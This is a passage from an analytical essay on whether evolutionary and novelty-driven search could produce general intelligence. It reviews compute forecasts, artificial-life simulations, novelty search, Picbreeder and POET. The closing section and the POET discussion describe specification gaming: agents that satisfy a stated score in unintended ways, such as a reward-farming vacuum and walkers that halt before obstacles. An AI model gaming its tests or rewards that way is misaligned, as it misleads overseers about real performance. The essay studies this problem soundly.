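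Yudkowsky's objection is a convincing reason not to predict a date from the amount of computation evolution used. Karnofsky's upper limit is sound if a rerun would work and the estimate includes everything the rerun needs. But the estimate leaves out the environment, and some runs might fail, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is an unreliable upper limit.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

Cotra's combined forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. By 2022 she had moved her middle estimate to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says forecasts usually range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

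Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Based largely on a study of image classifiers, she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the real gain was about 200 percent. Computing also grew faster than she expected, so the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A later version of the model using the new figures gives a date of about 2030.

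Yudkowsky was therefore right that the 2050s were too late, although Alexander sees no sign yet of the new approach that Yudkowsky expected to replace deep learning. The evolution anchor had little to do with either result. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network learning tasks that last hours or days. The faster progress was in training neural networks, so it brings the forecast forward without reducing the computation a rerun of evolution would take.

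## Simulated worlds with no fitness function

Nobody yet has enough computing power to rerun evolution in full, but for more than thirty years researchers have run small simulated worlds in which programs or simple animals live, breed and die without being scored. The populations have repeatedly evolved behaviour that nobody planned. However, none has evolved anything close to an animal mind, and several stopped becoming more complex early on.

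### Programs that copy themselves

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, described Tierra, a world whose organisms are short computer programs. They live in a shared block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions and take turns running on the processor. Ray wrote the first organism by hand. Its 80 instructions find its own beginning and end, reserve a free block of the same size, copy the organism there and release the copy as a new organism. Copying sometimes flips a bit. Once the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper begins to delete organisms, mostly older ones and those that make many errors.

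Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Programs in Tierra locate parts of their own code by searching for short marker patterns, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, so they used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby.

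Organisms with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that overcame it. Hyper-parasites appeared next, capturing a parasite's processor time and making the parasite copy them instead of itself. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction organisms evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and 27-instruction cheaters exploited the groups. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

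Ray argued that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because a designer who decides in advance how organisms are scored prevents them from finding new ways to exploit one another. The new kinds of organisms that evolved in Tierra support his point about novelty, but each is just another way to get code copied. The most intricate adaptation he reported, from a run of 15 billion instructions, was a loop that wasted less processor time by copying three instructions per pass.

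Because Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, it couldn't show where self-copying comes from. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with a "soup" of 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and cuts it in two again. Since code and data occupy the same bytes, either program can overwrite itself or its partner. In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

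The team got similar results in other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. On the Z80, the first replicators were often replaced by better ones that used the chip's built-in command for copying blocks of memory. No replicator appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest one the researchers could write took 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none either. Selection can't accumulate improvements until something can copy itself, so a long first replicator is very unlikely to appear.

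The 2024 paper credited the replicators mainly to programs modifying one another, since replicators appeared about as often without random mutation. Some of the same researchers have since revised this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. Drawing programs at random took 29 million programs to produce one, but only 450,000 if half of the bytes were instructions. Also favouring a byte value that helps a program find the start of its partner cut this to 94,000. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to take over the soup.

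The fast random searches relied on people who knew what a replicator needs. They are a small example of successful aiming, at a target simple enough for the designers to understand completely.

### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable or more complex things, though researchers have no agreed definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) requires only continuing novelty, while *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) also includes functional complexity and adaptation.

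Complexity is harder to measure than length, because a program can be full of junk. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, asked how many other programs would behave in the same way. Tierra has 32 possible instructions, so each carries 5 bits. In simplified form, the complexity of a program with L instructions is

C = 5L − log₂ W

where W is the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour. Suppose a program has 80 instructions, and 20 of them could be anything. Then W is 32²⁰, and the complexity is 400 − 100 = 300 bits, the same as for 60 instructions that all matter.

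Standish applied this measure to a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions. The longest organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. Ray's original organism had a complexity equivalent to about 70 instructions. A type that appeared more than 3 billion instructions later was 397 instructions long, but its complexity was equivalent to only about 34. Standish cautioned that the results depend on what counts as the same behaviour, which he judged from how organisms interacted in pairs.

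Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used data compression instead. Their measure compares how varied the individual characters in the soup are with how much compression software can shrink the whole soup. Random noise scores about zero, and a soup full of copies scores high. The measure is good for detecting when a replicator takes over, but it is a poor guide to how sophisticated the replicators have become, because a soup filled with one short program can score high.

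Whether a simulated world is still evolving can also depend on what we measure. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a grid on which patterns of coloured cells compete. The computer picks two cells at random and scores the patterns they belong to with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into an effectively arbitrary number. The higher-scoring pattern then copies itself, with errors, over the other. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, typical patterns never grew beyond two or three cells, so evolution had stopped, judged by size. But patterns that had never appeared before were still emerging after 20,000 steps.

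The hash score decides individual contests but doesn't reflect any goal of the designers. It also doesn't fully determine which patterns persist, because crowded patterns interfere with one another, and the average score can fall as they spread.

### Foraging and predation without a reward

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger world of simulated animals, called agents. They call this world an "ecological game". An ordinary game of this kind specifies the players, the possible states of the world, the available actions, how actions change the world, and each player's reward. An ecological game omits the reward and adds a record of which agents are alive and who their parents were.

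The largest worlds had 1,024 by 1,024 cells and held more than 60,000 agents. An agent needs water, energy and biomass, which it uses to make offspring. Total biomass never changes, and an agent that dies leaves its biomass where it stood. Each agent can rest, turn left or right, step forward, attack, eat any of the three resources, or reproduce.

Each agent has a small neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable values, that determines its actions. The network has no memory, so the agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment. Each offspring inherits a copy of its single parent's network, with a small random change to every value. Nothing else changes the network, so agents don't learn during their lives.

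Long-distance foraging evolved in a world called Beach, where dry land borders water. Agents that wandered ashore often couldn't find their way back and died there. Their biomass stayed on land, so the population in the water ran short of biomass and shrank. In a typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, agents without a compass died out after about 185,000 steps. When the researchers gave the agents a compass, some began walking inland after about 150,000 steps to eat the biomass and then returning to water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

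The researchers counted foraging as having evolved if the biomass lying on land fell by at least 10 percent from its peak. They ran four worlds of each kind:

| Grid | With compass: foraging evolved | With compass: died out | Without compass: foraging evolved | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
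| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs per setting is a small sample, but a further comparison of 192 runs confirmed the pattern. Populations on 128 by 128 grids died out at about 25 times the rate of those on 512 by 512 grids, and foraging evolved about six times as fast on the larger grids.

The researchers tested whether large worlds were more reliable only because each amounts to many small ones side by side. They compared 4 worlds of 512 by 512 cells, 16 of 256 by 256 and 64 of 128 by 128, so that each set had the same total area and number of founders. Foraging evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium-sized ones, but unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that a large world supports more agents trying out different behaviours, and that local successes spread slowly enough for rival behaviours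 to survive.

Predation depended on vision. In an all-water world of 512 by 512 cells, agents that could see the 7 by 7 patch around them attacked in about 1.5 percent of steps and made roughly three kills for every four attacks. Blind agents attacked three times as often but made about half as many kills per attack. The sighted agents also found food more efficiently, and their average population was more than twice as large. But a high kill rate doesn't always indicate skill. On smaller grids, some blind populations matched or exceeded the sighted agents' kill rate, perhaps because blind agents tend to crowd together, so any attack is likely to hit something.

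These results are good evidence that survival alone can produce useful behaviour in simple networks. The networks are still very far from general intelligence, which requires the ability to learn. Some of the foraging may be little more than a fixed rule. Foraging evolved in every run with a compass on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, but less reliably around a lake or a channel, where no such simple rule works. Extending vision from 7 by 7 cells to 9 by 9 brought no clear benefit, probably because an agent without memory can do little with distant information. The researchers also chose the sensors, including the compass, in advance, so evolution could only improve how the agents used them.

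The networks in one of the largest runs perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, compared with the 10⁴¹ in Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animal brains. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told John (2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*) that nobody yet knows whether evolving a virtual octopus or bird would require a world on the scale of the Earth or only a small, well-designed one.

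### Preferences that come back in

Some famous results from artificial worlds come from populations that had a goal. Avida resembles Tierra, but its organisms can get extra processor time by completing computing tasks that the researchers choose. According to *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, critics object that Avida's organisms don't interact directly and that the researchers added the tasks to stop evolution from stagnating.

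*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes Avida's best-known experiment, led by Richard Lenski, who also founded the 12 populations of bacteria. Organisms often evolved complex logic functions by building on simpler ones, provided that selection favoured the simpler ones too. No particular intermediate stage was essential. The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build complex abilities in layers, as Valiant proposed, when each layer brings a benefit. But the researchers chose which functions brought a benefit, so this was not goal-free evolution.

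*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), a short single-author paper, describes a more recent attempt to remove the fitness function completely. Each world held 512 agents, and those with longer genomes used more energy. The program at first rewarded agents for acquiring energy, then gradually reduced that reward to zero. Sharma counted a run as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of twelve runs stayed active, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 82 percent.

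The complexity of the agents' behaviour, measured by compression, levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. Sharma then let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, hoping they would create new challenges for one another. In the sham controls, agents used the energy needed to release the chemical, but no chemical reached the surroundings. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, complexity had not grown in either group, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally complex in both. Because of the sham controls, this result is more informative than the seven active runs, at least for this type of agent.

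Genesis has no single fitness score, but its selection rule is still a fitness function, with three parts and no fixed weights. *Genesis* says the program chooses survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction. Under this kind of ranking, one agent beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Sharma's companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), describes a more modest condition for survival, a limit on metabolic cost that every newborn has to meet.

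The program also keeps an archive of unusual genomes, removes lineages that become too dominant, and brings archived genomes back when novelty falls. This favours genomes that differ from others, much as novelty search does, and a designer chooses which differences count. More than 90 percent of runs failed without the archive, compared with 42 percent with it. The archive may also have inflated the measure of activity, since a restored genome brings its old changes with it. Genesis is therefore weak evidence that evolution stays active when only survival and reproduction determine what persists.

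### Agents that start with human knowledge

In *TerraLingua* (2026), each agent is a language model that lives on a grid and needs food. Agents die when they run out of energy or reach the end of a fixed lifespan, and they can spend energy to reproduce. They also leave notes, which other agents can read, edit or destroy, and which can outlast their authors.

The notes developed over many generations of agents. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to an energy-sharing protocol and a detailed master plan. In another example, some agents issued orders to report to a command centre, others replied with manifestos for freedom, and new orders followed. A separate language model, which couldn't affect the world, read the logs and classified what had happened. This can reveal developments that nobody thought to measure, but the results depend on what that model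 labels as interesting.

The agents start with knowledge of protocols, manifestos and division of labour because their models were trained on human writing. These models do not change during a run, and offspring inherit only personality traits, with slight alterations. TerraLingua therefore shows only how culture can accumulate among agents that are already capable.

### Why the worlds level off

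If small populations were the main problem, larger worlds should remove the plateau. The foraging experiments support this up to a point, but evolution in Hash Chemistry became less varied on larger grids. Once the grid was more than about 300 cells wide, many runs ended with a single giant structure that covered about 65 percent of the grid.

The cause was that the program picks contestants by choosing two cells at random. A pattern that occupies a tenth of all filled cells therefore takes part in 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of contests, and larger patterns get more chances to copy themselves. The edges of small grids had cut off growing structures before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama removed the edges by joining opposite sides, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids. Scale seems to strengthen whatever the rules already favour, which can be foraging or sheer size.

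Patterns grew larger when they competed only with nearby neighbours. More kinds of pattern appeared when the outcome sometimes depended on which two patterns met, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that no single pattern could beat all the others.

Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws are the obstacle, and plans an experiment with 100 worlds whose physics can evolve. Worlds that sustain more complexity would leave more copies, so complexity would be the fitness function, applied to worlds instead of agents. But the laws of physics on Earth did not change while life became more complex, which counts against this explanation. A richer set of fixed laws might be enough.

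A third possibility is that the encoding is too poor for the genome to express anything more complex, however long evolution runs. In later versions of Genesis, Sharma replaced the original genome with a small network that generates the agent's behaviour and can gain new parts by mutation. In one run, the network grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations, while a run limited to 52 nodes stagnated after 1,200.

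This evidence is promising but thin, because it comes from a single random seed. The new version also let the environments evolve and protected unusual networks from "fitter incumbents", which presupposes some ranking of fitness. Sharma argues that the growth was useful, because performance collapsed when 90 percent of the connections were removed. But performance was stable until 80 percent were gone, so much of the network may have been redundant. Tierra's programs had already grown longer without becoming more complex, so room to grow is not enough to produce complexity.

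Standish reports a simpler explanation, that organisms in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. This explanation fits the evidence best. Avida's organisms became more complex when researchers added arithmetic tasks, so their encoding was not the obstacle. The explanation also agrees with Kaznatcheev's finding that populations on hard landscapes keep making small improvements, which suggests that when improvement stops, the world may have been too easy.

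An environment that keeps requiring more intelligence needs a source of new challenges. In Tierra, organisms challenged one another for a while, but they were always competing to copy code. A designer can instead add harder tasks, as in Avida, but must then decide which tasks lead toward general intelligence.

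## Experiments that compare seeking a target with seeking novelty

A designer who scores candidates by how close they come to a goal assumes that the closest ones are on their way to it. Suppose a robot has to find a maze's exit, 100 metres due north. One corridor leads straight toward the exit but ends at a wall 10 metres short of it. The only open route starts southward and takes the robot 150 metres from the exit before turning back. If robots are scored by how near the exit they finish, those that hit the wall score well, and those that set off along the open route score worse than ones that never move. Selection soon fills the population with robots that drive into the wall.

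This score is a deceptive objective: steadily improving it leads the search away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can free them, which seems like a step backwards. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because designers then know less about the intermediate steps. The usual remedy is a series of easier tasks that lead up to the final one, but to write a good series, the designer must already know those steps.

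### How novelty search works

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, proposed novelty search, a method that rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for making progress toward a target.

The designer first chooses a way to describe behaviour in numbers. For the maze, two are enough, the coordinates of the place where the robot finishes. The program runs each candidate, records its description and compares it with the rest of the population and with an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

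ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

The candidates with the highest scores reproduce with small random changes. Any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold also joins the archive, and the cycle repeats. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the exit, but only to determine when to stop.

If k = 3, a robot that hits the wall where hundreds have already hit it might finish 1, 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours and score 1.3. A robot that turns south might finish 20, 30 and 40 metres from its nearest neighbours and score 30. The second robot reproduces, even though it is farther from the exit. Once enough robots have gone south, doing so is no longer novel, and a robot has to go farther along the route to score well.

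### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of reward using NEAT, a program that evolves neural networks by starting with small ones and occasionally adding nodes and connections. The first two groups differed only in the reward. In a third group, they chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
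| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. Other researchers have since found the same pattern. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, a related method that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded in 67, and rewarding closeness never succeeded.

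The second test measured how far a simulated two-legged robot could walk in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those evolved for distance walked 2.88 metres. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best one evolved for distance.

A robot needs a regular rhythm to walk, but its first attempts at one usually end in a fall, so selecting for distance discards them. Novelty search at first rewards new ways of falling. When those run out, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80 percent of its runs, while more than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

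### Images that nobody set out to find

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network drew each image by computing the brightness or colour of each point from its coordinates. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and NEAT produced the next 15 from them. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed further. Some arrived with a particular picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no target. Its users found thousands of interesting images, including a car, an apple, a dolphin and a skull.

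The skull image took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and visitors chose each one because they liked it. Nothing in these earlier images suggested that they would lead to a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used each of six Picbreeder images as a target. They kept the software and the encoding but replaced the visitors with a fitness function that compared each image's brightness at every point, and its contrast between neighbouring points, with the target's. They ran evolution 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

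| Target | Runs that succeeded | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | 57 | none |

The line of ancestors that led to the skull amounts to 74 × 15 = 1,110 images, while a single failed run examined 4.5 million. The encoding can't have caused the failure, since it had already produced all six images.

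A poor measure of similarity is a more plausible explanation, and Woolley and Stanley checked for it. When they supplied the correct network structure for the simple pattern, so that evolution had to find only the five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate measure would have made things worse, because the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations and would have received even lower scores.

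The comparison still favours Picbreeder more than it should. Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after visitors had found them, and the figure of 1,110 leaves out every lineage that led somewhere else. The same kind of bias affects conclusions drawn from our own existence. Someone who had wanted a skull from the start would probably not have got one. Woolley and Stanley say even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and visitors who came with a specific goal often found the site frustrating. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance is a bad guide to a distant target, but it doesn't support the claim that breeding without a target would reach a particular one.

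They answer that repeating a result is the wrong test, because natural evolution never produced the same organism twice. They would instead judge an evolutionary algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That makes sense if any interesting outcome will do, but it is less useful to a designer who wants general intelligence and would not be satisfied with something like a dolphin.

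### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent later reproduced Picbreeder's skull image, which evolution guided by a fitness function had failed to do. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random connection strengths, to return the right colour at every point, and its skull looks identical to the original.

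Gradient descent could reproduce the skull as a target because it used more information than the 2011 search. It uses the error at every point in the image, whereas the 2011 fitness function reduced each image to a single number. Similarly, a learner can solve Valiant's parity rules from individual cases, which selection on totals cannot do. The network's layout also helped, since gradient descent failed to reproduce the image on Picbreeder's original, unlayered network.

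The two networks differ greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues could display each node's output as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts, and different nodes handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is an irregular patchwork through all 12 inner layers and becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing one connection in the bred network might make the skull wink or open its mouth, while any such change in the trained network distorted the picture.

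Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can match in everything we observe and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them.

The likely cause is the order in which features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, before there was a face, so later features inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture and learned the two halves separately.

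The paper examines only three images in depth, though it also tests some simpler explanations for the disorder. The disorder remained both when the researchers used a different type of node and when they changed many connections at once in random directions. A harder problem is that people chose the parents on Picbreeder, and people like symmetry, so the tidy structure may come as much from human taste as from the absence of a target. Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks don't settle which mattered more, because their experiment removed the people and added a target at the same time.

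Novelty search offers a partial check because it involves no human taste. Its networks had about a third as many connections as those evolved for a goal (25 against 67 in the medium maze, and 88 against 273 in the walking test). This suggests that the target is at least part of the cause, although a small network isn't necessarily well organised.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned addition separately for each kind of object. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have learned one general procedure, or it may have seen enough examples to cover the gaps, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different architecture might remove the flaw.

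### Obstacle courses that change with the walkers

In all these experiments the task stayed fixed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks evolve too. POET starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and builds up a collection of up to 20 obstacle courses, each with its own walker that it trains on that course. From time to time it makes new courses by altering ones whose walkers are doing well, and keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, favoring the most unusual. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

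These transfers sometimes helped in ways that nobody would have planned. On flat ground, one walker had learned to move without fully standing up. POET sent a copy of it to a new course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to flat ground, where further training took its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

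Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had invented and solved. They first trained new walkers directly on five of the hard courses, with five attempts at each. A walker needed 230 points to pass, and the best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to go forward and stop before the first serious obstacle. This is one of many cases in which a population has met a stated target in an unwanted way.

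The next control trained a walker on steadily harder versions of the target course, starting from flat ground. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of target course but failed for the two harder classes. Finally, the researchers ran POET with transfers switched off, and it solved no courses in the hardest class.

As with Picbreeder, the researchers chose their targets from what the open-ended method had already achieved. The training budget also favoured POET. Each attempt in the gradual control got as many training steps as POET had used on the target course's own line of ancestors, including transfers. That excluded the steps used on other branches, and a whole run could use about half a million steps (20 courses for 25,200 rounds). But the control without transfers doesn't depend on this budget, and it is the best evidence that detours through other courses mattered.

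POET is weaker evidence against using objectives at all, because every walker trains to maximise a stated score. Unlike ordinary training, POET pursues many targets at once and lets them change. Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee reaching any particular target, though they think it may sometimes be the more promising way to reach one. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original test domain was limited and that there was no general measure of open-ended progress.

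### Can ambitious goals be reached by aiming at them?

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue from results like these that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search, so searching for a fixed objective may limit what anyone can achieve. Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extends the idea from algorithms to human achievement. De Vladar's review of the book summarizes its thesis as saying that people who want to fulfil ambitious goals must give up aiming at specific objectives and explore without direction.

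In the chapter *Case Study 2*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that the goal of human-level AI has misled the field, because researchers judge work and decide what to publish by its apparent progress toward that goal. They see no reason to think innovation works differently in AI than it does elsewhere.

*Abandoning Objectives* is more cautious. It warns against concluding that novelty search is "better", and suggests using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them. On this milder view, a score is useful when the solution is near and misleading when it is far away. The experiments support this view well, but the book's stronger claim faces several difficulties.

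### What the designer still has to choose

In novelty search, the designer defines what counts as "different". *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward therefore all depend on the designer's beliefs. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) likewise says that someone has to use prior knowledge of the task to fit the description of behaviour to the problem. In the maze, describing robots by where they finished was already a strong hint, since the task was to finish in a certain place.

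Lehman and Stanley tested how much the description of each robot matters. Recording 200 positions along its path (400 numbers) did no noticeable harm, and neither did most coarser descriptions. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when the description only distinguished the 16 squares of a 4 by 4 grid, though about three times more slowly. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. This description can't distinguish a robot stuck at the wall from one on the right route if both are equally far from the exit.

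A designer therefore needs to know much less than the route, but still has to choose a description that distinguishes the stepping stones from one another. This is easy for a maze, but nobody knows which differences between simple nervous systems matter for general intelligence, so a designer would have to guess or rely on a trained model of what people find interesting.

Novelty search also does badly when there are too many ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search's success rate fell from 98 percent to 5 percent. With no walls to confine it, a robot could always reach somewhere new by driving farther outside, without learning anything about the maze. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) reports that novelty search can perform poorly in behaviour spaces that are very large or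 include features irrelevant to the task, and adds a fitness score to compensate. According to *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018), searches in boundless spaces need some push toward quality.

Lehman and Stanley reply that rewarding closeness did no better in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100. The reply is fair, but it means some problems defeat both methods. They also suggest that a minimum standard could limit the search, as the need to survive and reproduce does in nature. In their view, natural evolution is partly a passive search for novelty in which anything that meets that standard can persist, though they stress there is no evidence it explicitly seeks novelty. If they are right, evolution on Earth avoided deception because it had no distant target, but this did not make general intelligence a likely result.

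Many later methods combine the two rewards. Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different kinds of solution and try to improve each kind. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which the best solution these algorithms found was better than the one found by methods that looked only for the best. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), however, argues that deceptive problems can be solved without deliberately maintaining diversity.

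### Goals too vague to score

*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (Hertzmann, 2022) argues that many of Stanley and Lehman's examples did involve an objective. Stanley and Lehman describe how Elvis Presley's signature sound arose from playing around in the studio without a plan. Hertzmann replies that Presley and his band had gone there to record a good song, a goal too general to determine what the song would sound like. The same is true of Picbreeder, whose visitors wanted good pictures even if they had no particular picture in mind.

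Hertzmann also doubts that open-ended search is distinct from optimisation. He thinks novelty search, when used to find a path, is essentially a variant of a standard planning algorithm that spreads out through the available space until it reaches a chosen goal.

Stanley and Lehman could answer that a goal like "record a good song" can't mislead people in the way a distance score does, because it gives them no measure of which half-finished tune is closest to success. That is a good defence of exploration, but it narrows the thesis considerably. They would then be objecting to judging early steps by how much they resemble the result, rather than to having an ambitious aim. The designer of an artificial evolution would also still face the practical difficulty of giving a program some rule that stands in for Presley's ability to hear whether a song was good.

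### Language models as a counterexample

Since 2015, language models have gained broad abilities through training on stated measures of error and reward. The book's argument would give us reason to distrust this kind of training, so the models' success is a serious exception to any general rule that ambitious outcomes cannot be reached by aiming at them.

One reply is that the stepping stones were made for other purposes. Engineers developed graphics chips largely for video games, and people wrote the training text for many different reasons. On this view, the objective worked because the goal was already near. This is plausible and agrees with the milder view, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because we can tell whether a goal was near only after someone has reached it or given up.

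Another reply is that the training objective was not general intelligence. The models were scored on predicting the next piece of a text, not on how closely they resembled a human mind, so training may have avoided the problem that made the runs aimed at the skull fail. But the developers wanted broad ability, chose this simpler objective because it seemed to produce that ability, and succeeded.

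Kumar and colleagues offer a third reply, that these models may be like the copied skull, with correct output but a disordered internal structure. They expected this disorder to cause problems mainly at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little training data. Anthropic reported that its 2026 models improved at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, which is hard to explain if the problem is severe. A milder form of the problem could still make such models learn less efficiently than they otherwise would.

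## Why selection meets the stated target and misses the intended one

A deceptive objective keeps a search from reaching its target. Even when a search does reach its target, a candidate may have earned the top score in a way the designer didn't want.

Ecoffet and colleagues trace such failures to differences between what they call the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. The ideal objective is the outcome the designer intends, including what the designer takes for granted, such as that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the selection rule. The agent incentives are what an evolved agent itself pursues, as people pursue food and sex.

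One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. Its designer wants a clean floor, but a cleaner that punctures its own bag can collect the same dirt again and again, earning more reward than one that cleans the room and stops. Selecting for the highest reward therefore favors a cleaner the designer doesn't want, whatever the machine itself may be pursuing.

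### How a loophole wins

Suppose that the honest candidates in a search score at most 60 out of 100 so far. One candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the test and scores 95, and the designer keeps whichever candidate scores highest. The chance that at least one of n candidates exploits the flaw is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The chance of finding the exploit is about 1 percent with 100 candidates, 63 percent with 10,000 and 99.995 percent with 100,000, so a designer with more computing power is more likely to end up keeping it. In an evolving population, candidates with the exploit also leave the most offspring, so lineages without it may die out before they can improve. Those lineages can win only if they reach 95 before the exploit appears, which is less likely the harder the real task is.

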